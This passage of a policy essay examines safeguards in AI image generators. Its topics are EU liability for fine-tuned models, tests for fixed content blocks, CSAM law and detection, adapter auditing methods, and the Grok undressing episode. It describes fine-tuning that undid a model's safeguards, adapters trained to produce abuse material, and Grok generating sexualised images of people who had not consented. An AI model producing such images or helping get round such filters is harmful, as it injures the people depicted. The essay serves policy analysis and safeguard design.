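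Under the Commission's guidance, as summarised in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, that person's duties cover only the modification. By this standard, most customers who fine-tune a model on twenty photographs would not become its providers.

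The standard fits safeguards badly, though. Fine-tuning on a few dog photographs was enough to make a model generate guns again, so a change can be small by the measure used for general-purpose models and still undo a safeguard. The guidance is also about models, whereas the new bans apply to systems, so a court could reach a different result.

*The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test to separate substantial modifications from insubstantial ones. For safeguards, a sensible test would at least check whether the forbidden output became easier to obtain, because the amount of training predicts that poorly.

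The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that a free system can still count as being on the market if a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid service could therefore fall within the ban. A hobbyist who posts an adapter may fall outside this part of the ban, but using the adapter to make the banned material could still break the rule on use.

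Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that providers use their contracts with customers to restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed, or to state that a customer who releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. It also suggests making the customer pay if the customer's breach gets the provider fined. But makers of open models could lose some exemptions under the AI Act if they ban certain kinds of fine-tuning. Those exemptions are for models under free and open-source licences, which must let people use, modify and distribute the model.

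The regulation doesn't exempt open-source releases from the new bans, but its preamble says that corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how the provider released it. That should mean lighter duties for the maker of a downloaded model, who can only improve the next release and ask hosting sites to remove dangerous adapters.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but wanted clear limits on liability. Köver reports that the group fears holding open-source developers responsible for every conceivable misuse would cripple research and leave the market to a few large companies. This is a fair objection to unlimited liability, but a much weaker one to asking a maker to clean its training data and test for misuse that anyone could foresee.

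The European Commission may soon give clearer answers. It has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the Commission's earlier guidelines, from February 2025, do not cover these bans. Such guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Until the court rules, a host would be wise to assume that it is responsible for every fine-tuned model on its servers.

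### Six tests for a fixed block

The European bans cover only two kinds of content. For any other category, a provider can ask six questions before taking the choice away from its customers:

1. Is the content illegal almost everywhere?
2. Does making it do harm before anyone shares it?
3. Is there a victim who did not consent?
4. Are lawful uses rare?
5. Can a filter recognise the category from the content alone?
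6. Is a mistaken block cheap?

The questions about harm and consent matter most because their answers can justify a block. There would be no reason to block images of purple staplers on every model, even if a filter could recognise them reliably and its mistakes would hurt hardly anyone.

Harm to someone who did not consent is a reason to overrule the customer, because neither the customer nor its users can waive that person's protection. Lack of consent isn't enough on its own, because journalists and cartoonists constantly depict people who haven't agreed to it. The person depicted must also suffer a serious injury, and embarrassment or criticism usually doesn't qualify.

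Whether an image causes harm before it is shared matters because the provider decides whether to refuse a request before anything has been published. If the harm would come only from publication, a social network, an editor or a court can deal with the image later, when they will know far more about its context. For example, a misleading picture of a politician does little damage while it stays on its maker's hard drive. But if making the image is itself harmful, these later remedies come too late to prevent that harm.

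People disagree about whether a picture can injure someone who never learns that it exists. One argument that it can is that a finished file is easy to leak, so making it exposes the victim to a risk they never accepted. Another is that making it is already a wrong, much as secretly filming someone in a changing room is wrong even if nobody watches the film. Under the European regulation, the test is whether the person consented to the making of the picture, even if nobody has shared it.

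Requiring that content be illegal almost everywhere addresses a different worry, that the provider is imposing its own taste. If nearly every country forbids something, a customer has little reason to complain when it is blocked. But this shouldn't be the only test. Governments can agree on bad laws, and many would forbid pictures that ridicule them. A new harm may also be legal in most places, as undressing apps were for several years, because legislators haven't addressed it yet.

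The more lawful uses the blocked content has, the more honest customers lose, even if the filter works perfectly. A ban on all nudity would be easy to explain and would protect the neighbour, but it would also block the medical school's work every day. If there are few lawful uses, the provider can keep the block and approve exceptions, as Google does for some videos. This works poorly when thousands of customers need approval, because somebody has to read the applications.

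When software cannot recognise a category, a provider may be tempted to block a wider one. Software cannot see consent in a picture, so a provider that wants to stop sexual images made without consent may block all realistic sexual images of real people, or all sexual images, as Google's policy does. The wider block is easier to apply but also blocks more lawful uses. The provider should then justify the category it actually blocks, which may be much larger than the one it wanted to stop.

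The harm from wrongly blocking an image depends on what else the provider does. When Imagen blocks a picture, Google doesn't charge for it and suggests rephrasing the prompt. A mistake is then a minor inconvenience for someone making a birthday card, but a bigger problem for a newspaper on deadline. If the provider also suspends the account or reports the user to the police, a mistake can do serious harm. A provider can therefore justify an automatic block on weaker evidence than an automatic report, and should set separate thresholds for the two.

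Some simple arithmetic connects these practical questions to the harm. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged picture really belongs to the forbidden category, $H$ the harm of letting a forbidden picture through, and $C$ the cost of blocking a permitted one. Blocking flagged pictures does more good than harm if

$$pH > (1-p)C.$$

Suppose 100 requests in a million seek a forbidden picture. The filter catches 90 of them and also flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 innocent requests. Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged requests are forbidden, so $p$ is about 8%. The block is then worthwhile only if letting one forbidden picture through is more than eleven times as bad as blocking an innocent one. That seems easy to accept for a sexual picture of the neighbour, but not for a rude joke. This calculation leaves out that blocked users may go elsewhere, which lowers the benefit of blocking.

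Blood in a picture book fails most of the tests for a fixed block. It is legal, a picture of an invented wolf has no real victim, and surgeons and film-makers have many good uses for images of blood. A filter can recognise blood well enough to make an adjustable block practical, but that alone doesn't justify a fixed one.

Google's fixed filter on sensitive personal information is harder to judge. A victim, such as the owner of a credit card, may be harmed as soon as the model reveals the card number to a user. Software can recognise the format of a card number, but it can't easily tell whether the number belongs to the person asking. Lawful uses are common, since businesses routinely handle such details. Fixing this block is still reasonable, mainly because of the possible harm to the victim and because most users can type in the number themselves. However, a business that needs to process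 its clients' records could fairly ask for an approved exception.

To justify a fixed block, a category should involve serious harm to someone who did not consent, and laws across most of the world should normally support blocking it. The practical tests then determine whether a fixed block would do more good than an adjustable filter or an approval rule. A category should not be fixed simply because it passes four of the six tests.

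### Who should apply the tests?

Customers know their own uses best, but they are poor judges of harm to outsiders, who don't pay them and may be strangers. They can help the provider most by identifying which lawful uses a proposed block would stop.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide what everyone must accept, because voters can remove legislators, courts can review their laws, and outsiders such as the neighbour can vote too, at least in their own country. The EU's legislators also weighed the cost to free expression. They limited the ban on intimate images to realistic depictions of identifiable people, excluded images made with consent, and asked providers of general systems only for reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those limits overlap much of the tests for consent and lawful use.

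But a legislature can't choose a threshold for every classifier, and its law applies only within its borders. The provider has to turn "reasonable and adequate" into a working filter. It also sees failed requests, new ways of evading the filter and mistaken blocks long before legislators do.

The provider has its own bias, though. Allowing an unlawful picture may lead to an investigation and a large fine, while blocking a lawful one may lose one sale or none, so a cautious legal department will tend to block too much. But a company may block too little if it thinks looser rules will attract users.

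Many people object that private companies should not set rules for speech. A company that runs one popular base model can make a picture unavailable in thousands of products without a vote, a hearing or an announcement. Customers can switch providers, but that helps little if all the large providers copy one another's block lists. The objection is strongest for politics, religion and humour, where speech is partly meant to express disagreement. It is weakest where the company refuses to help one private person injure another, for example by making a fake nude of a neighbour, because freedom of speech does not entitle anyone to use a company's servers for that.

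Regional rules partly address the objection. If a picture is illegal in one country and acceptable in another, the provider can block it only where the law requires, so the strictest government doesn't set the rule for the whole world. But the provider still enforces bad laws in the countries that have them, and users can disguise their location. Regional rules also work poorly when the victim and the user live in different countries. A French block does little for a victim in Lyon if a former colleague abroad can make the picture and send it to people in France.

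A proper appeals process can also help correct mistaken blocks. Google invites people to send feedback when they think a block is wrong, and business customers can ask their account team about changing a threshold. An appeals process would go further, with a human reviewer, a deadline and a reason for each decision. The provider could then use successful appeals to correct the filter for everyone.

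The neighbour also needs a way to appeal. A person who finds a sexual fake should be able to report it without an account, and the host should trace the fine-tuned model that made it and retest that model. If the host does nothing, the person can use the European complaint procedure.

A provider should also publish its list of fixed blocks, with a reason for each and regular figures on mistakes. It need not publish every threshold, since that would help people get round the filter. Google, for instance, withholds the scores from some of its more sensitive filters. But before customers build a product, they should know which requests it can never fulfil, and they should be able to challenge the reason for any block.

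## Why is child sexual abuse material blocked everywhere?

The case for a fixed block is strongest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nearly every country bans it, most of it injures a real child, and publishers, medical schools and newspapers have no use for it. The block needs more justification when a model has invented the child. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that the government could not punish a man for keeping such pictures at home. A provider that refuses to make them therefore needs reasons that don't depend on a real child having been photographed.

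### Harm to children who exist

Much AI-generated CSAM shows a real child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe offenders who use AI to make new pictures of children whose abuse was photographed years ago. A survivor who has escaped the abuser and had every known photograph added to block lists may still appear in new pictures more violent than the originals. Other offenders start with an innocent photograph from social media.

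By the end of 2025, investigators had identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many of these cases, the offender knew the child and had direct access to them. These findings come from *Generative AI (GAI)* by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

Offenders also use fakes for blackmail. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, so the offender faked one and threatened to share it unless the child sent real ones. The threat works because classmates and parents may believe the picture is real. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 13% of US victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to create the material.

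Some of the people making these pictures are children. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported being the victim of a deepfake nude. Teenagers who make them give motives such as curiosity, peer pressure and revenge, and may not realise that they are committing a serious crime. Blocking these requests protects the classmate who would have been depicted, and may also keep the teenager who made the request from being prosecuted.

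Realistic fakes also make it harder to find children in danger. Investigators who find a new picture must work out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing, and they may spend days looking for one who doesn't exist. Editing a real photograph with AI can remove details that would have helped them identify the victim. A wholly invented picture can hinder investigators too, though usually only once somebody shares it or the police seize it.

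A model may also be harmful because it was trained on real abuse material. Researchers found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, and developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material. In a pending class action, survivors allege that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok model on real abuse material. YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) carried a headline about the suit in August. This allegation is separate from the episode in early 2026 when Grok users made sexual fakes of real people.

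### Do pictures of invented children lead to abuse?

The evidence is mixed on whether synthetic material encourages its users to abuse children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey of people who use CSAM, in which those who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. The viewing may not have caused this, since people already inclined to abuse may also view more. The same paper cites population studies in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, coincided with lower rates of sexual offending. Those studies compared whole societies over time, so other changes could explain the drop.

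Some philosophers have argued that material made without any child could serve as an outlet and prevent abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that using it alone and without limit is different from supervised treatment, and that online communities may encourage the user to go further. They leave open whether carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, might help some people avoid offending. That question is for clinicians and researchers, and a company could not answer it by turning off a filter for the general public.

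A provider can justify its block without settling this dispute. It usually can't confirm that the child in a picture is invented, especially on a fine-tuned model, where a customer may have trained the adapter on photographs of a real child. If the provider allowed sexual pictures of "fictional" children, it would be relying on the requester's word that the children were invented. A realistic picture can also mislead investigators, whether or not it shows a real child.

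### What the NCMEC and IWF figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports concern something other than AI-generated abuse pictures, so the jump that year doesn't show a comparable increase in those pictures.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
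| CSAM in training data, from other companies | more than 12,000 |
| Users who used AI on an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to make CSAM | more than 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | more than 133,000 |

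About three-quarters of the reports therefore concern material that companies found, or thought they had found, in training data. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that Amazon's reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Even without Amazon's reports, more than 182,000 reports involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM.

The confusion began with NCMEC's reporting form. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for different reasons. Amazon ticked it about 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, for files in training data that its scanner matched to known abuse images. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had set the scanner to catch anything remotely similar to a known image, so many of the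 matches were false.

The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that NCMEC's Fallon McNulty told Bloomberg the volume raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards Amazon had. Amazon responded by telling Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the detail needed to act on them. NCMEC said Amazon's reports had improved significantly by early 2026.

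An MIT press release still repeated this misunderstanding in July 2026, describing all 1.5 million as reports of AI-generated CSAM. WebWire published the release as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted material had labelled only about 11,000 files that way, so their labels miss most AI-generated material.

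The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse images and has them taken down. It found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including pictures of children under two. The IWF counts images it found, while NCMEC counts reports that companies and the public submit, often without anyone confirming what the file shows, so the two figures can't be added or compared directly. Some of the IWF's increase may come from searching more, but an increase this large probably reflects real growth.

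### The law on wholly synthetic images

The European Union, Britain and the United States all treat sexual pictures of real children as a crime, but they differ on pictures of children who don't exist.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic sexual images of children and sexual images of anyone who appears to be a child. Member states may exempt anyone who makes a realistic image only for private use, if no real abuse material was used to make it and nobody else is likely to see it. In June 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revised directive that explicitly addresses AI-generated material. The revised directive still needed formal adoption at the start of December, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an association of reporting hotlines. The AI Act's duty on providers already applies.

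British law is stricter and treats a computer-made image that looks like a photograph as if it were one. Making, sharing or possessing a realistic sexual picture of an invented child is therefore a crime, even at home. But in a survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 40% of British adults thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or weren't sure.

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't cover obscene works or sexual images of real children, whether or not those images are obscene. A work is obscene if, by community standards, it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

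| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sexual image of an invented child | A crime, but states may exempt some images made for private use | A crime to make, share or possess | A crime to make or share if obscene; one appeals court protects possession at home |
| Drawing or cartoon | Largely left to national law if not realistic | A crime to possess if pornographic and obscene | The same obscenity test |

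### United States v. Anderegg

The American position on possession comes from *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. According to the opinion, Meta reported in 2023 that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Police traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer. The government alleged that he had used Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of young children, but conceded that the charged images showed no actual child.

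Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, which relies on three Supreme Court cases.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish home possession of sexual images of real children, because the aim was to protect the victims and destroy the market for their abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that used no real child. The court said the reasoning of *Osborne* did not apply because making such images involved no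 abuse.

The Seventh Circuit had to decide whether to treat Anderegg's images like ordinary obscenity, under *Stanley*, or like images of real children, under *Osborne*. The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop and software had crossed state lines, but the court observed that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material showing adults. The court answered that the decision was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

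The government then gave four reasons for treating the images like those of real children. Offenders could use them to groom children; the images could make abuse seem normal; banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images; and as fakes became more realistic, prosecutors would struggle to prove that any picture showed a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. It had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its old arguments. The judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to today's image generators, but their court was bound by the Supreme Court, so they upheld the dismissal of the possession charge.

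Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The decision is also limited to his circumstances, meaning obscene images that depict no actual child and stay in the home. It does not cover a fake made from a photograph of a real child. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered images of real children affect those children's interests, and it left the separate ban on such images in place.

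In a concurring opinion, Lee and one other judge asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. They said the analysis might change if developers or offenders train models on real abuse images, because demand for synthetic images could then create demand for real ones, which was the worry in *Osborne*. The government hadn't raised this, so the court had no evidence on it. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

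The ruling does not require companies to make these pictures, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The opinion also repeats an older holding that the right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone sell or give it to you. A company whose hosted service generated such a picture and sent it to a user would be doing something much closer to production and distribution, which the government can still prosecute. The company also could not know whether the picture would stay in the user's home.

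### Drawings, young-looking adults and other hard cases

A fixed block still needs a boundary, and the word "child" doesn't settle every case.

**Drawings.** A cartoon can be illegal even though it doesn't mislead investigators and may not depict a real person. In the United States, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that no real child appeared in them, but another federal appeals court rejected the argument because obscenity is unprotected either way. A provider can reasonably block sexual depictions of children in every style, since few honest customers want them and a user could otherwise request a drawing and then make it realistic. But it shouldn't block mere nudity. An art history publisher, for example, should be able to illustrate a naked cherub like those in church paintings.

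**Adults who look young.** An invented person has no date of birth, so the provider can judge age only from the prompt and from how old the person looks. Under British law, a computer-made image likewise counts as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives, even if some physical features are those of an adult. A filter that works this way will block some pictures that a customer honestly meant to show a 22-year-old. On a service that permits adult content, the customer can usually ask for someone who looks older, so the loss is small. The loss is greater for real adults who look young, because a service may refuse to make sexual pictures of them that they have a right to make of themselves.

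**Medical images.** The medical school may need to teach paediatric surgery, and a diagram of a child's anatomy with no sexual purpose is not CSAM. American courts have long worried that broad bans might cover medical books. After verifying the school's identity, the provider could allow schematic drawings while still blocking photorealistic images of nude children. Students who need photographs can use existing textbooks, whose publishers obtained consent.

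**Family photographs.** A parent might upload a picture of a toddler in the bath and ask the model to remove a shampoo bottle. The picture is innocent, but a classifier may flag it because the child is naked. Refusing the edit wastes a few minutes of the parent's time, whereas automatically reporting the parent may lead to an investigation of the family. The provider should have a trained person review an ambiguous picture before treating it as evidence of a crime.

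Some survivors may want to depict what happened to them. A model can help them make a picture of a frightened child behind a closed door, which shows no sexual act. It will refuse to show the act itself, and this is a real loss for survivors, who have a better reason to ask than almost anyone else. But the provider can't verify that reason, and an offender could give the same one.

**Unclear ages.** If a prompt is sexual and the person's age is uncertain, the provider can weigh the harm of producing CSAM against the harm of a mistaken refusal, as in the previous chapter. If producing CSAM is a thousand times as bad as refusing a lawful picture, the provider should refuse whenever the chance that the picture is forbidden is above about one in a thousand. A filter this strict makes sense only for requests that are already sexual. If the provider applied it to every picture containing a young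 face, the children's publisher couldn't draw a family at the beach.

### Hashes and classifiers

The oldest way to detect CSAM is hash matching. A program converts a known abuse image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of other files, so a company can check for known images without storing them. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, but a perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses the image, so it can also catch near-copies.

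NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had access. Matching files against the list catches so much because offenders circulate the same material for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the reports NCMEC has received. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the videos in the 2025 reports were unique.

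Hash matching compares files against a list of known images. It is useful for checking the training pictures and photographs that customers and users upload, but it catches almost nothing in a model's output, because newly generated images aren't on the list. The roughly 30,000 reports of people uploading a file with a prompt suggest that checking uploads is well worth doing. However, Amazon's experience shows that a perceptual match with a loose threshold also flags pictures that merely resemble a known one, and these false matches add up across a huge training set.

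Classifiers estimate whether a new picture is child sexual abuse material. A company may train one directly on such material, with help from an organisation that can lawfully hold it, or it may combine a detector for sexual content with one that estimates age. The combined approach needs no illegal training data, but an error in either part can make the result wrong. Age estimation is especially unreliable around 18.

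Kale and colleagues point out that accurate classifiers need real examples of what offenders do, which most organisations can't obtain. There is also no public benchmark, so outsiders can't easily compare companies' classifiers. Before reporting a person, a provider should have evidence beyond a classifier's score, such as a hash match that somebody has confirmed or a series of explicit prompts.

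### Testing a model without breaking the law

Companies normally test a safeguard by asking the model for forbidden pictures, counting how many get through, and fixing the gaps, but testing for CSAM this way can be a crime.

Kale and colleagues describe what developers, hotlines and police may do with abuse material in the United States. Developers may use hash lists, but with narrow exceptions they may not hold abuse images or train on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold the material and help others build detectors, but they may not generate it to test a model. Only law enforcement may generate it for testing, and police forces might lack the money or technical skill. Testers can't rely on *Anderegg*, because the charge of producing obscene images survived in that case.

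Companies therefore avoid such testing or use proxies, which are lawful concepts that stand in for the forbidden one. For example, researchers have used eyeglasses in place of nudity to study whether a model can combine two things it learned separately. Proxies are useful for comparing training methods, but a model that passes a proxy test might still produce the forbidden material, because offenders look for weaknesses that the test may not reveal.

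Companies publish little about what they have done to prevent CSAM. Kale and colleagues examined the documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found sections on child safety and CSAM only for the two versions of OpenAI's Sora. Five generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no published safety documentation of this kind. Generators without a section on child safety may still have safeguards, but a customer choosing a base model can't tell.

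European law may allow some testing, because the relevant offences apply only to someone who acts "without right". INHOPE explains that national law can use this phrase to protect certain criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. The exception depends on national rules, so a company may not be protected just because it calls its work research. It would need to find out who can authorise a test in the country concerned, and under what conditions.

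In Britain, a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an abuse image, but not to making one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models. Under such a scheme, specialists could examine a base model in secure conditions and tell the provider how often its safeguards failed, without sending the provider any images.

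Kale and colleagues want governments to create similar routes for vetted institutions, and they acknowledge the risk of leaks and of trauma to staff. Those risks are a reason to keep the number of testers small, but some testing is still justified because offenders test the models anyway.

### Checking an adapter without making pictures

A hosting site faces this problem with every adapter somebody uploads. Gaussian probing, a method MIT announced in July 2026, avoids it by examining what the adapter does inside the model (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*).

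The auditor loads the adapter into its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt. As the model starts removing the noise, the auditor records the numbers inside selected layers and discards the rest, so no picture ever appears. Repeating this with many samples of noise and averaging the results gives a profile of the adapter:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

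Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ samples of noise, and $H^{(t)}$ is the set of internal numbers at step $t$ of $T$. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the profiles of harmful adapters from those of harmless ones.

The researchers worked with authorised organisations that held adapters specialised for CSAM, and the researchers themselves never handled the training images. They tested 18 of these adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for the larger SDXL and 74 for FLUX. The method caught all of them. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX. It also flagged between about 2% and 4% of adapters for adult pornography, though some of those may have been trained on abuse material. A simple disguise made a rival method much less accurate but did not weaken this one.

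Those results are impressive, but the samples were small. A method that missed 15% of harmful adapters would still catch 18 in a row about one time in twenty, and the researchers caution against expecting near-perfect detection in practice. If a site received 100,000 ordinary FLUX adapters, a false-alarm rate of 4.2% would mean wrongly flagging 4,200 of them. That is too many to report to the police, but perhaps few enough to hold back while a specialist looks at the evidence.

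Africa and colleagues propose a check that needs even less computation. In each layer, their program finds the main direction in which the adapter changes the base model's numbers, then combines these directions into a single fingerprint, without running the model or using a graphics processor. Across several datasets and base models, the fingerprint showed what subjects an adapter had learned. A site could scan every upload this way and use Gaussian probing only on suspicious ones.

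Gaussian probing tests whether an adapter was trained directly on abuse material. It doesn't cover users who combine several adapters, or merge models, to get a result that none of them would give alone. So a host that screens every upload still has to check the generated images.

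## When should sexual images of a real person be blocked?

Because a child can't consent to a sexual image, a provider can decide whether to block one from its content alone. For an adult, the decision depends on consent, which the image doesn't show. Suppose a woman uses a photographer's fine-tuned model to make a nude portrait of herself, and her former husband later uses the same model to make the same picture without her consent. The two files could be identical, but only his would be abuse. Non-consensual intimate imagery therefore fails one of the six tests, because no filter can recognise it from the content alone.

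A sexual image of a real person passes the test of doing harm before anyone shares it, because the finished file can leak and the image often isn't made in private. On the 4chan request board, one person asks for a fake and a stranger makes it, so at least two people have the picture from the start. On X, Grok posted altered photographs as public replies, so nobody could have stepped in between the making and the sharing.

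### What happened with Grok

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said it had warned xAI in August 2025 that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch. In late December, X added a button for editing images. Users could also ask Grok to change a photograph in somebody else's post by mentioning it in a reply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a flood of requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually.

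*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) is a study of Grok's output by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, collected without selecting for any kind of content. One of Google's Gemini models classified each image. It detected people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. It classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger and 6% as showing a public figure.

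Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions for clothing and gender. With 100 images, a figure near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and Bouchaud makes no claim about images outside the sample. The 53% is also not the share of images that show nudity or were made without consent.

The best clue to whether people consented is who made the request. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person replying had not written the original post. These figures include people who only wanted a question answered, and the person who posts a photo isn't always the person in it. Still, because few images showed public figures, Bouchaud concludes that the overwhelming majority probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

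Other researchers tried to estimate the total. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January. Conger and colleagues estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the group examined a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. If so, the figure for children is based on only about 100 images, and mistakes in judging age could change it considerably. The estimates count different things, but all indicate abuse on a very large scale.

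AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing minimal attire on X had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. But users could still get far more explicit pictures from Grok's own website or app than they could on X. A main purpose of a central guardrail is to prevent this kind of gap, where xAI restricted one way of reaching Grok and left others open.

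In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such material was still on the service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. A prompt filter could have caught those requests.

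### What regulators could reach

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the European Commission also opened an investigation on 26 January and that California began an inquiry.

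On 3 February, Ofcom explained why it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot at all if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it generally covers a picture made without an internet search only if other users can see the picture or it is pornographic. If the picture is pornographic, the service must check users' ages. Age checks may keep children from seeing fake nudes of real people, but they don't stop adults from making them.

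Ofcom tested X and Grok in February and March with accounts it ran itself, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. According to the latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), dated 14 October, Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. It has not yet decided whether X broke the law, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

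The Commission's case was also still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, already required X to assess and reduce such risks. But a law about platforms applies to an image generator only when the generator is part of a platform, as Grok was on X. It would not cover a standalone program that digitally undresses people and gives the file to one user.

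The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November. They claim that the companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). No court has ruled on that claim.

### Duties to remove and duties not to generate

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the main federal law in the United States and deals with publishing these images. British law also covers making them and even asking for them to be made.

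| | US: Take It Down Act | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual fake of an adult and keeping it | Not covered | A crime since 6 February 2026, as is asking someone to make one |
| Sharing the fake | A crime if it could pass for a real picture and meets other conditions, including harm or intent to harm | A crime, as is threatening to share it |
| Hosting pictures that users post | Platforms must remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering such pictures, and remove them swiftly |
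| Supplying the generator | No duty to prevent such pictures | New offences cover tools for making them; the Online Safety Act leaves out some chatbots |

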